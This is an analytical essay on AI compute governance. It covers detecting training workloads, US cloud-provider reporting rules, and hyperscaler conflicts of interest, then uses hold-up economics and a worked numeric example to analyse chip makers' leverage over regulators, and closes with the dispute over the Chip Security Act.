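Those were single-GPU jobs, which matter least to a regulator. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised jobs that used several GPUs, because the traffic between chips revealed them. But the largest test machines had eight GPUs, and a leading model needs tens of thousands.

The results also assume that nobody has falsified the readings. A cloud company that checks a customer can ensure this because it controls the machines, but a company with something to hide can supply false readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator would then need chips that protect their own counters and sign the measurements. The regulator would again rely on the chip maker, this time to check the cloud company.

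A regulator with its own meters might not have to rely on the operator's reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. However, somebody has to enter the building to attach the probe, and the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

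*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the repeating pattern of the training cycle in simulated data on a building's power use. The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise tested escaped detection over a full day in 13 percent of runs, and in small experiments it required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Other work with a similar pattern can also set off the detector.

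If the method works in real data centres, a regulator could find out for itself that someone was training a model in a building. It would still need the provider's records to learn which customer was responsible and whether that customer had permission.

Ansari points out that even with better meters, the line between training and inference may stop being a sensible basis for rules, because developers increasingly improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers. An authorizing body might then have to license large-scale computing of every kind, which would make the provider's billing records more important than they are now and classifying workloads as training or inference less so.

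### What the US government has asked of providers

On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The order was originally aimed at hackers who rented American servers.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 extended the idea to AI. Companies had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, along with its location. Cloud companies were to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. American developers had to report their own training runs of that size, but the order did not say who would check those reports.

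A cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second contains about 100,000 H100s. The 38,000 chips in the example above would have fallen well below that threshold, although they could complete a reportable training run in 90 days. The government would have learned of the run only from the developer or, if the customer was foreign, from the cloud company.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement both orders. According to the National Law Review, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes and report foreign customers' large training runs if the models could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have kept records and verified the identities of foreign customers. The department could also have restricted access for certain foreign customers or countries. Heim and colleagues note that the proposal gave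 nobody explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might cause harm later, and that it did not cover risks from models developed in the United States.

The new administration rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks had a separate legal basis in Trump's 2021 order, but the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal, based on a March 2025 copy. The government returned to remote access in November 2026 with a rule that requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

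This record gives little evidence of how providers would behave as enforcers, because the US government never gave them that job for AI training in general. It does show that the government looked to cloud companies for information it lacked, and that a change of president was enough to end much of the scheme.

### Companies that would check themselves

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If these five companies cooperated, a regulator would reach most of the world's AI computing power.

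The four largest cloud operators also develop large AI models. Epoch AI ranks Google as the largest owner of AI computing power, mainly because of its TPUs, which Google designs itself. Google also runs the data centres that house these chips and trains its Gemini models there. If a rule limited the size of training runs, Google would be counting the operations used to train its own models. Amazon also designs AI chips and has an AI division, though a less advanced one.

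The same companies supply the best-known independent developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes arrangements in which the developer and the cloud company share the revenue.

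These interests can conflict. Google competes with Anthropic and might welcome a reason to delay Anthropic's next model, but it also makes money when Anthropic does well. A regulator could not easily tell which interest, if either, had influenced a report from Google about Anthropic. The direction of the bias is easier to guess when a provider reports on its own laboratory.

Heim and colleagues say that a provider and a developer with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections, and licences that a provider would lose if it failed to check its customers properly. They would also consider using antitrust law against the partnerships that create the strongest incentives. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, out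 of concern for competition rather than safety.

The engineers who run the cluster might notice a false report, and a hyperscaler that filed one would risk losing many other customers and government contracts. These risks may deter outright lies. They would do less to deter a company from interpreting an unclear rule in its own favor, such as a rule on whether two successive training runs count as one.

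### What a single provider cannot see

Some developers have no outside provider. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, before SpaceX bought xAI, it was the only major independent developer that owned most of its computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, but both are reportedly interested in owning more, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. As developers buy more of their own chips, outside companies can check less of their work. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that own their machines, but those companies would then be checking themselves.

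A customer can also split its work among several providers so that each sees only a part below the reporting threshold. Banks call this structuring. A company can fairly easily add up work split among its own data centres, but nobody can add up work split among different companies unless they share their records. If every operator reported to a regulator, the regulator could see the total, which a single cloud operator could not.

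Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that a reporting system would work. Providers would check customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which could use code numbers in place of customers' names. The aim is to delay evaders. They assume that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months, and they count a method as effective if evading it would stretch this to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

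Having few cloud providers makes it harder for a developer to stay below a compute threshold by splitting work among them. A new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and the new model needs 10^27, the developer must use more than ten providers to keep each part below the threshold. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies in the world could host such work. But if better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with 2 × 10^26 operations, three providers would be enough. The regulator would have to lower the threshold, which would then cover more customers and smaller providers.

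Many of those smaller providers are neoclouds. A little under a quarter of the world's AI computing power belongs neither to the five largest hyperscalers nor to Chinese companies, which own just over 5 percent. Neoclouds own part of that remaining share. They may have fewer staff to investigate customers and depend more on each customer's payments. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), McQue reported on suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to US AI chips. Microsoft also rents some machines from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers, so Microsoft knows the customer while the neocloud runs the hardware.

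Strict duties for all cloud operators would help make checks more reliable, but Heim and colleagues warn that the cost could keep small companies out of the market and concentrate more power in the hyperscalers. The authorizing body could then depend on fewer firms.

### Replacing a cloud operator and replacing a chip designer

An AI developer can replace its cloud operator, at least in part. OpenAI and Anthropic each use more than one, and a hyperscaler that made permits difficult to obtain could lose business to its rivals. An authorizing body could encourage such switching by letting developers train large models only with approved providers. Developers that use NVIDIA chips would still depend on NVIDIA after changing cloud companies.

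The technical obstacles are lower as well. A cloud operator's control comes from possession of the machines and the customer accounts. A government with authority over the building could install its own meters, demand the logs or, as a last resort, cut off the electricity, all without a secret key. It could hire data-centre engineers from many companies, but hiring would not get it NVIDIA's signing key.

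A hyperscaler's capacity is harder to replace than its skill. Each of the leading US hyperscalers owns more AI computing power than all Chinese companies combined, according to Epoch AI. If a regulator withdrew its approval from one of them, the others would be unlikely to have enough idle chips for all its customers, and new data centres take time to build. The regulator might therefore tolerate poor checks by a hyperscaler that it would punish in a neocloud. If the five largest companies objected to a rule together, the developers who rent from them would have few other providers to turn to.

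A government that wanted to limit training next month could do so only through cloud operators, because licensed chips are years away and even a firmware update would take months. Once chips could enforce a licence themselves, the regulator would depend less on the cloud operator's honesty and more on the chip designer's. It would still need the operator's records to decide which customers should have a licence.

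## How does being irreplaceable give a firm leverage, and is that regulatory capture?

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how companies influence their regulators, and most of this work explains why officials or politicians come to serve an industry. The best explanation of how a firm could influence honest officials comes from economists who study contracts between companies.

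### What regulatory capture means

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the classic account of industry influence, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. A state can tax people and ban competitors, which no company can do alone, so companies have good reason to seek its help. In the early 1930s, US railways were losing freight to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that, across the country, weight limits tended to be higher where railways carried freight over longer distances and faced less competition from trucks.

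In Stigler's account, an industry provides votes and resources in exchange for such favours, with resources including campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now closely associate the article with the idea.

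Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give a stricter definition. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. They expect anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
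- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a substantial part of the shift.

They set this standard because almost any regulation leaves some firms better off, so a firm's gain is weak evidence of capture. They also require more than a suggestive document. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what Olney expected.

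The public interest is hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the aims of laws that elected politicians have passed. For compute authorization, that would mean comparing the authorizing body's rules with the law or treaty that created it. That comparison would miss any concession the firms obtained while politicians were drafting the law.

The best-known channels of capture are money, jobs and information. A company can donate to a politician's campaign, or an official can hope for a well-paid job in the industry (the "revolving door"). Lobbyists supply facts that may be true but selective. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, covers all of these as well as coercive pressure, such as a threat to punish an official who rules against the industry. Other work emphasises culture, since officials who spend years with an industry may come to share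 its assumptions without noticing. *Regulatory capture’s third face of power* (Li, 2023) traces cultural influence through a study of digital provisions in trade agreements.

Through all these channels, an industry changes what officials want, believe or fear. A firm that is hard to replace can change what officials are able to get without changing any of these.

### The power plant and the coal mine

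*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) explains this kind of leverage with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long-term supply contract, but the contract cannot list every impurity that might later matter. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, which is more expensive to mine, but the contract allows the mine to deliver high-ash coal. Bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal.

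Economists call this hold-up. The mine has not bribed or misled anyone at the power plant. The plant's manager may understand the situation perfectly and still have to pay.

The mine's leverage comes from the gaps in the contract. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes the specific rights a contract lists from residual rights, which cover everything else. The owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it.

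A law on compute authorization would have gaps too. It could require NVIDIA to write firmware that checks licences, but it could hardly settle in advance how a chip should respond if the check fails on a lawful customer's machine, which operations on a new kind of chip count towards a limit, or how quickly NVIDIA must fix a newly discovered flaw. Unless the law provided otherwise, NVIDIA would decide these questions, because it holds the signing key.

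Most purchases carry little risk of hold-up because, as Williamson (1979) explains in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, a buyer of standard goods can easily turn to another seller. The risk arises when one side makes an investment that would be worth much less with a different partner, and the current partner might be opportunistic, pursuing its own interest "with guile". Williamson assumes only that some firms behave this way and that a buyer cannot easily tell beforehand which ones will. An authorizing body that trained its inspectors and built its licence servers around NVIDIA's chips would have made this kind of investment.

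The power plant can protect itself by buying the mine, because it can then dismiss a manager who refuses to dig cleaner coal. But Hart adds that the purchase would achieve little if the manager were indispensable, because the manager could demand a huge pay rise for obeying. A government that took over NVIDIA's signing key could have the same problem with the engineers who understand the firmware. Taking ownership also discourages innovation, because a manager who needs the new owner's permission to try an idea, and may lose part of the gain, has less reason to think of one.

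If the power plant's owner foresees the risk of depending on one mine, it can build at an equal distance from several and accept higher transport costs. An authorizing body could similarly choose a cruder mechanism that several firms know how to provide.

A regulator's position differs from that of the power plant in Hart's example in two ways. In the formal models behind the example, both sides can see what the contract left out, whereas an authorizing body may not know what a chip can do. The power plant can also pay the mine with money, while a regulator is more likely to offer a weaker rule.

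### Influence without a demand

A firm may influence policy without asking for anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position because governments depend on companies to invest and create jobs. Officials expect a policy that businesses dislike to reduce investment, so they avoid it before any company complains. Political scientists call this the structural power of business. Similarly, an authorizing body's staff might drop a proposal because they expected NVIDIA to struggle with it, even if nobody at NVIDIA had heard of it.

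The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies have the most influence over technical questions that the public ignores. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians have more to lose by deferring to business. If this holds for compute authorization, chip makers and cloud operators would have more influence over a firmware standard written with little public attention than over a widely reported decision to halt AI training. The standard might matter more than the decision, because it would determine what officials could halt.

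Firms can also depend on governments. In a later study of the 2008 bank rescues, Culpepper and Raphael Reinke contrasted Britain with the United States. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could turn down the British government's capital. The large American banks relied on their home market, so the US government could press even the healthier ones to take part in its rescue. NVIDIA needs American customers and American export licences, which puts it closer to the position of the American banks when it deals with Washington. It would be in a stronger position against an international body that controlled neither.

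### Firms between the regulator and the regulated

Regulators in many fields already rely on private firms. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship among a regulator, a target whose behaviour it wants to change, and an intermediary that helps it do so. Private auditors who inspect food imports or certify factories are intermediaries. A regulator uses them because they have staff, expertise, independence or public trust that it lacks.

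In compute authorization, NVIDIA would be an intermediary between the authorizing body and the AI developers that use its chips. Microsoft would be an intermediary when it checked a customer and a target of regulation when it trained its own models. Abbott and colleagues note that such overlaps are common and that their effect on the quality of regulation depends on the case.

They define capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do, as one party dominating another in a way that restricts the other's freedom to do its regulatory job. An intermediary can dominate a regulator because it learns from daily work which rules are failing and how to revise them, and it may then recommend the revisions that suit it. For instance, inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites because documents are cheaper to check and give more consistent results, so they urge regulators to write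 rules that inspectors can check on paper.

In *Enriching the RIT framework*, a concluding article on the same model, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress that it matters who selects the intermediaries and how. A regulator with ten qualified auditors to choose from can dismiss one that gives self-serving advice, but it has no alternative to NVIDIA for the firmware of an NVIDIA chip.

The division of labour usually proposed for AI chips would not remove this leverage. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe a licence that the regulator would renew and the chip's producer could administer. They also warn that cloud companies have a profit incentive to grant too much access, so ideally regulators would make the decisions and companies would enforce them. This would stop a company from giving a favoured customer too much access,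 but the regulator would still need the company to enforce its decisions, and the company could bargain over the terms.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how such bargaining might go. An honest authorizing body must choose a rule that will matter for eight years. Over that time, a strict rule would be worth 100 to the public and cost the chip maker 40, while a lenient rule would be worth 60 and cost the maker 10. The benefits arrive evenly, so the strict rule is worth 12.5 a year and the lenient one 7.5. The maker offers to build what the lenient rule needs but refuses to build what the strict one needs. Another firm could enforce the strict rule, but only after four years of preparation.

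| Outcome | Value to the public | Cost to the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| The maker enforces the strict rule at once | 100 | 40 |
| The maker enforces the lenient rule at once | 60 | 10 |
| The body waits four years, then another firm enforces the strict rule | 4 × 12.5 = 50 | Lost business only |

The body would like the outcome worth 100, but the maker will not supply it. The body accepts the lenient rule, which is worth 60, because waiting is worth 50. This is the best it can do for the public, but the public is still 40 worse off than it would have been with a willing maker.

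The result depends on how long a replacement takes. If it takes *d* years, waiting is worth 12.5 × (8 − *d*). This equals 60 when *d* is 3.2, so the body should wait for any replacement that would take less than 3.2 years. Another party could take over some of a chip maker's tasks in months and others only after years, so the same maker might have a great deal of leverage over firmware and almost none over licence renewal.

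If replacing the maker takes four years, the body should accept any rule worth more than 50, so a clever maker would offer just over 50 rather than 60. If replacement took only two years, waiting would be worth 75, and the maker would have to offer more than that. Each extra year of replacement time therefore lets the maker take another 12.5 from the public.

Urgency also increases a firm's leverage. If the danger would last only four years instead of eight, a replacement that took four years would be useless, and the body would do better to accept any rule that did some good. A firm would then have the most leverage in the emergency for which the public most wanted the controls.

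The body has two ways to improve on 60. The first is to pay the maker. Compared with the lenient rule, the strict one costs the maker 30 more and is worth 40 more to the public, so any payment between 30 and 40 would leave both sides better off. In Hart's formal models, the two sides would agree on such a deal. Politicians might find it hard to defend paying one of the world's richest companies to obey a safety rule, but they could offer other rewards. CNAS, for example, proposed rewarding security features with access to foreign markets. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects a similar exchange, in which manufacturers build in controls that outsiders can check and gain wider markets in return.

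The body could also accept the lenient rule for now and start preparing a replacement immediately. Four years of the lenient rule followed by four of the strict one are worth 30 + 50 = 80, so this is the better choice if the preparations cost less than 20. This option seriously weakens the argument that dependence gives firms lasting power, because the maker's leverage lasts only four years. The public still loses 20 plus the cost of preparing the replacement.

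The maker could try to prevent this by asking for a long-term commitment in return for its help. Chips sold in the first four years would also keep the lenient mechanism unless an update could change it. Few rivals would invest on their own in a replacement, because the maker could make it worthless by agreeing to the strict rule shortly before it was ready. The public would benefit from that late agreement, but it would probably have to pay for the replacement that brought it about.

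### What a fine would change

Suppose a law lets the body fine a maker that delivers the lenient mechanism when the rule requires the strict one. With a fine of 35, the lenient mechanism costs the maker 10 + 35 = 45 and the strict one costs 40, so the maker prefers to comply. Any fine above 30 has this effect, provided the maker believes the body would impose it. The fine for delivering nothing would have to exceed 40, because a maker that did no work would save the full cost of the strict mechanism.

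Governments can threaten penalties far larger than these relative to a firm's costs, but they might not carry them out against a firm they depend on. If they would, the firm loses the leverage it had in the first version of the example.

The maker's leverage returns if nobody outside the firm knows whether the strict rule is technically possible. The maker can say that it would gladly comply but no chip can do what the rule demands, and a court may be reluctant to punish a firm for failing to do the impossible. If the maker sees a one-in-two chance that the fine will survive a legal challenge, a fine of 35 has an expected cost of only 17.5, and the body would need a fine above 60 to change the maker's choice. With a one-in-four chance, the fine would have to be above 120. In general, the fine must be greater than 30 divided by the chance that the maker will have to pay it.

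This doubt also weakens the threat of replacement. If the body thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the strict rule is possible, waiting four years for another firm is worth 25 rather than 50. Even if another firm were ready tomorrow, the expected value would be only 50, less than the 60 on offer. The body would do somewhat better if it could try the other firm and return to the lenient rule if that failed, but the maker might not leave the offer open.

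A company that keeps its chip designs secret can easily create doubt about whether a rule is possible to implement. It may also sincerely believe that the rule is impossible and be wrong. An authorizing body would gain almost as much from having engineers who could read the designs and judge the claim as from having the power to impose heavier fines.

### Rules, timing and exemptions

If firms do have this kind of leverage, it should have different effects on what a rule measures, when it starts and whom it leaves out.

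A chip-based rule can cover only what the mechanism measures. A maker with leverage would steer the body towards limits on quantities its chips already record, just as inspection firms prefer rules they can check on paper. The body might then limit the number of operations per chip when it wanted to limit dangerous training runs. The maker would probably have strong influence over functions that only it can add, but little over checks on customers' identities, which any of several cloud operators could carry out.

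The body gains nothing by replacing a maker that will be ready before the replacement is. If a rival would need four years, the maker can promise the strict mechanism in three and a half and keep the job. Firms with leverage can therefore be expected to announce delays almost as long as a replacement would take, and to shorten them when a rival appears. In the worked example, each year of delay to the strict rule saves the maker 5 and leaves the public 12.5 worse off. But chip designers also have real deadlines, after which a new function must wait for the next generation. A delay of one generation could result from either leverage or a missed deadline, so timing alone is poor evidence of leverage.

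Exemptions are more revealing, because who is exempt affects a firm's sales and its own projects. A chip maker might seek exemptions for products just below a threshold, for its largest customers and for old chips it no longer wants to support. A cloud operator might seek one for its own AI laboratory. Old chips may lack the necessary parts, which would be a good technical reason to exempt them. There is no such reason to require licences from only one of two customers who own identical chips.

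Even then, someone would have to find out who had asked for the exemption. The favoured customer may have lobbied for it. Governments may also want to exempt their own armed forces without encouragement from a chip maker, as Buterin expects.

### Telling leverage from lobbying and from real limits

A lenient rule looks the same from outside whether the firm held out for it, lobbied for it or could not build anything stricter. Some kinds of evidence would separate the three:

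| Evidence | If the firm is using its position | If it is lobbying | If the limit is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another firm becomes able to do the work | The firm soon accepts stricter terms | It keeps opposing the rule | The other firm runs into the same problem |
| Independent engineers study the design | They find the strict rule feasible | They find the strict rule feasible | They find it infeasible for now |
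| The firm wins changes to several rules | They are rules that only it can carry out | They include taxes and other rules that need no help from it | They all involve the same technical problem |
| Officials' private records become public | Officials wanted the strict rule but could not get it without the firm | Officials came to oppose the rule or gave way to political pressure | Officials learned that the rule would not work |

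The arrival of a competitor would best show whether the firm's influence came from being irreplaceable or from lobbying, because its lobbyists, donations and former officials would all still be in place. If the firm dropped its objections within months, its earlier success was probably due more to the lack of an alternative. The test is imperfect because a competitor might also show that a supposedly impossible function works, and a firm that had been honestly mistaken would then change its position as well.

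The explanations can also be true together. A lobbyist's claim that only their firm can do the job is more persuasive when it is true. A real engineering limit can last longer than necessary if the firm has no reason to spend money on removing it.

Stigler thought researchers should infer a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. That method would find leverage nearly everywhere, since a company that helps write a rule will usually gain something from it. Carpenter and Moss reject such inferences and require proof that the industry acted, not just that it had a motive. Li observes that social scientists have struggled to identify how capture begins and persists. Structural power would be even harder to document, because officials who give up on a rule in advance may leave no record of a demand or a refusal.

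Before choosing a rule, an authorizing body could improve the evidence by asking firms to state in writing what their chips cannot do and why. It could then check those statements against the firms' later products. If a maker called a function impossible and then sold a chip with that function two years later, it might have made a breakthrough, but it would have to explain what had changed.

### Is this simply capture under another name?

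Carpenter and Moss could fairly object that their definition of capture already covers a firm that exploits its position. They say the definition does not depend on any particular mechanism. It applies to the wording of a law and to how officials carry it out, and it includes threats as well as bribes. A chip maker that withheld a function until the authorizing body weakened a rule would have deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. Dal Bó's review includes coercive pressure among the models of capture, and Abbott and colleagues have a category for intermediaries that capture a regulator.

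The objection is correct about deliberate hold-up, which is capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition even if every official is honest. They would call the worked example weak capture, because the public is still better off with the lenient rule than with no rule. In strong capture, the public would do better if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely.

Their definition does not cover officials who abandon a rule because they foresee difficulties with a firm that has done nothing, or a firm that truly cannot do what the rule requires. In both cases the authorizing body's dependence limits its choices, but the industry has not acted with the intent the definition requires. The broader definition that Abbott and colleagues use might include the first case, since domination does not have to be deliberate.

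The more important reason to treat leverage separately from capture is that the usual remedies for capture would do little about it. Limits on donations and waiting periods before an official can join a regulated company are meant to keep officials loyal to the public. Carpenter and Moss's book also considers consumer advocates inside the regulatory process and review by courts. In the worked example the officials are already loyal, and none of these measures would shorten the four years they must wait for another implementer. Staff engineers would help the officials judge a firm's technical claims, but the officials would still need the firm.

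A diagnosis of capture can also encourage the wrong response. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who detect capture are often quick to recommend deregulation. If the authorizing body in the example dropped its rule because the chip maker had weakened it, the public would lose the remaining 60 as well.

Researchers who favour using computing power to govern AI tend to discuss capture and dependence separately. Sastry and colleagues list capture as a danger of government control, since corporations might try to use the state's new powers for their own ends. In a footnote, they say they saw no sign in 2024 of computing providers using their existing power for political or ideological purposes, though they thought that might change. They also warn that if several parties had to approve each large training run, each would gain enormous power from its veto. A company whose signature is required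 on the firmware would have something close to a veto over new enforcement software, even if no treaty gave it one.

Gomes is more concerned with getting the manufacturers to agree at all. The FlexHEG project, which would put a tamper-proof security system into AI chips, would need the cooperation of very few private companies. Gomes considers adoption a greater obstacle than technical feasibility, and says "the hard part" is getting firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC to participate before any law requires it. But Gomes expects chip makers to prefer one international standard to many conflicting national ones. If that is right, a strict rule could save a firm part of what it now spends on complying with different governments' rules. If those savings exceeded 30 in the worked example, the maker would choose the strict rule even without a fine or a payment.

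## Who decided whether and when AI chips could be tracked?

Since May 2025, NVIDIA and members of the US Congress have argued about the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check that they have not been smuggled to China or another forbidden destination. This is a much milder demand than an operating licence because it would not stop a chip from working. The most discussed check depends on firmware that only the chip's maker can sign, so the dispute is an early test of whether a firm in that position can influence what a rule requires and when it starts.

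### Measuring distance with a clock

GPS would not help much, because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Transformer describes a popular alternative called delay-based location verification. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with the key its maker installed, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

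Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and nothing is faster. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for a distance of at most 150 km. Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds:

- The chip is at most 5 × 150 = 750 km away.
- Shenzhen, where market vendors have openly sold export-controlled H100s, is about 2,500 km away. A reply from there would take at least 2,500 ÷ 150, or about 17 milliseconds.
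- No part of mainland China is within 750 km of Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not there.

Optical fibre carries signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would put the chip within 500 km. A careful verifier would still use the larger figure, based on the full speed of light, in case someone had found a faster route. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds another 150 km to the estimate.

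A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, provided nobody has extracted its key, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. A slow reply might only mean that the network is busy. The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip was not in China. If a chip's new owner keeps it offline, it sends no reply, and officials would have to treat that as a reason to investigate.

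Tracking chips this way would cost little by industry standards. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out. The 100 to 500 landmark servers they propose would cost roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the real cost could be lower.

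NVIDIA made $2.4 billion in a single quarter from selling its less advanced chips in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That is about $26 million a day, roughly twice the highest estimate of what location checks would cost in their first year. The cost of building the system is therefore unlikely to explain the industry's resistance, though the possible loss of foreign customers could.

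### Nineteen months of bills and statements

The idea became public in early May 2025, when Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman who has designed computer chips and now wants operating licences, described his plans for a bill. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he thought the tracking technology was readily available and largely built into NVIDIA's chips already, and that independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* adds that two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses similar technology to track its own AI chips. ActuIA's *Foster Bill* reports that NVIDIA said at the time that it could not track its products after sale.

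Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May, and a House version followed on 15 May. The House sponsors included Foster and the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga (Mulligan, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) lists eight House sponsors from both parties. The requirement would take effect 180 days after the bill became law, so NVIDIA would have had until November 2025 if Congress had passed it immediately.

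Congress did not pass it, and by July both sides had allies. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, joined TechNet and other industry groups in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

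That summer, Chinese authorities questioned NVIDIA about the security of its chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, discussed the allegation that the chips contained backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device. In Transformer's view, the American bill helped cause these concerns. NVIDIA replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches, and explained why it considered both a bad idea.

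That reply was consistent with location checks, which need neither. It is much harder to reconcile with compute authorization, because an operating licence would also let someone other than the owner stop the chip, although the licence would be public and follow published rules, unlike a secret kill switch. In 2025, NVIDIA publicly rejected something close to the central mechanism of most authorization schemes but said less about the narrower question before Congress.

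In December 2025, NVIDIA announced software that partly met the demand. The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that the company had demonstrated the location feature only in private, and that a spokesperson described the service as a way to watch the "health and inventory" of GPUs. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

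Three months later, in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill again, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill with a longer deadline that same month.

Foster contradicted the association in an interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November 2026. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do what the bill required. By his account, their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. According to Bot Mutiny and Newsroom America, NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

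Foster is a co-sponsor with an interest in showing that his bill is practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. All the statements could also be true. NVIDIA may have had no way to track chips in May 2025 but known how to build one, while the association may have doubted that every chip maker could do it everywhere by the deadline. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". If the quotation is accurate, the company had already conceded much of what Foster reported, although MIT Technology Review thought his account went further than anything NVIDIA had made public.

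On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. It now described the software as a tool for verifying the identity and location of products in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA also promised to keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips were where they should be. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reported that Huang was due to answer questions from Congress that week about how the company's chips had reached China.

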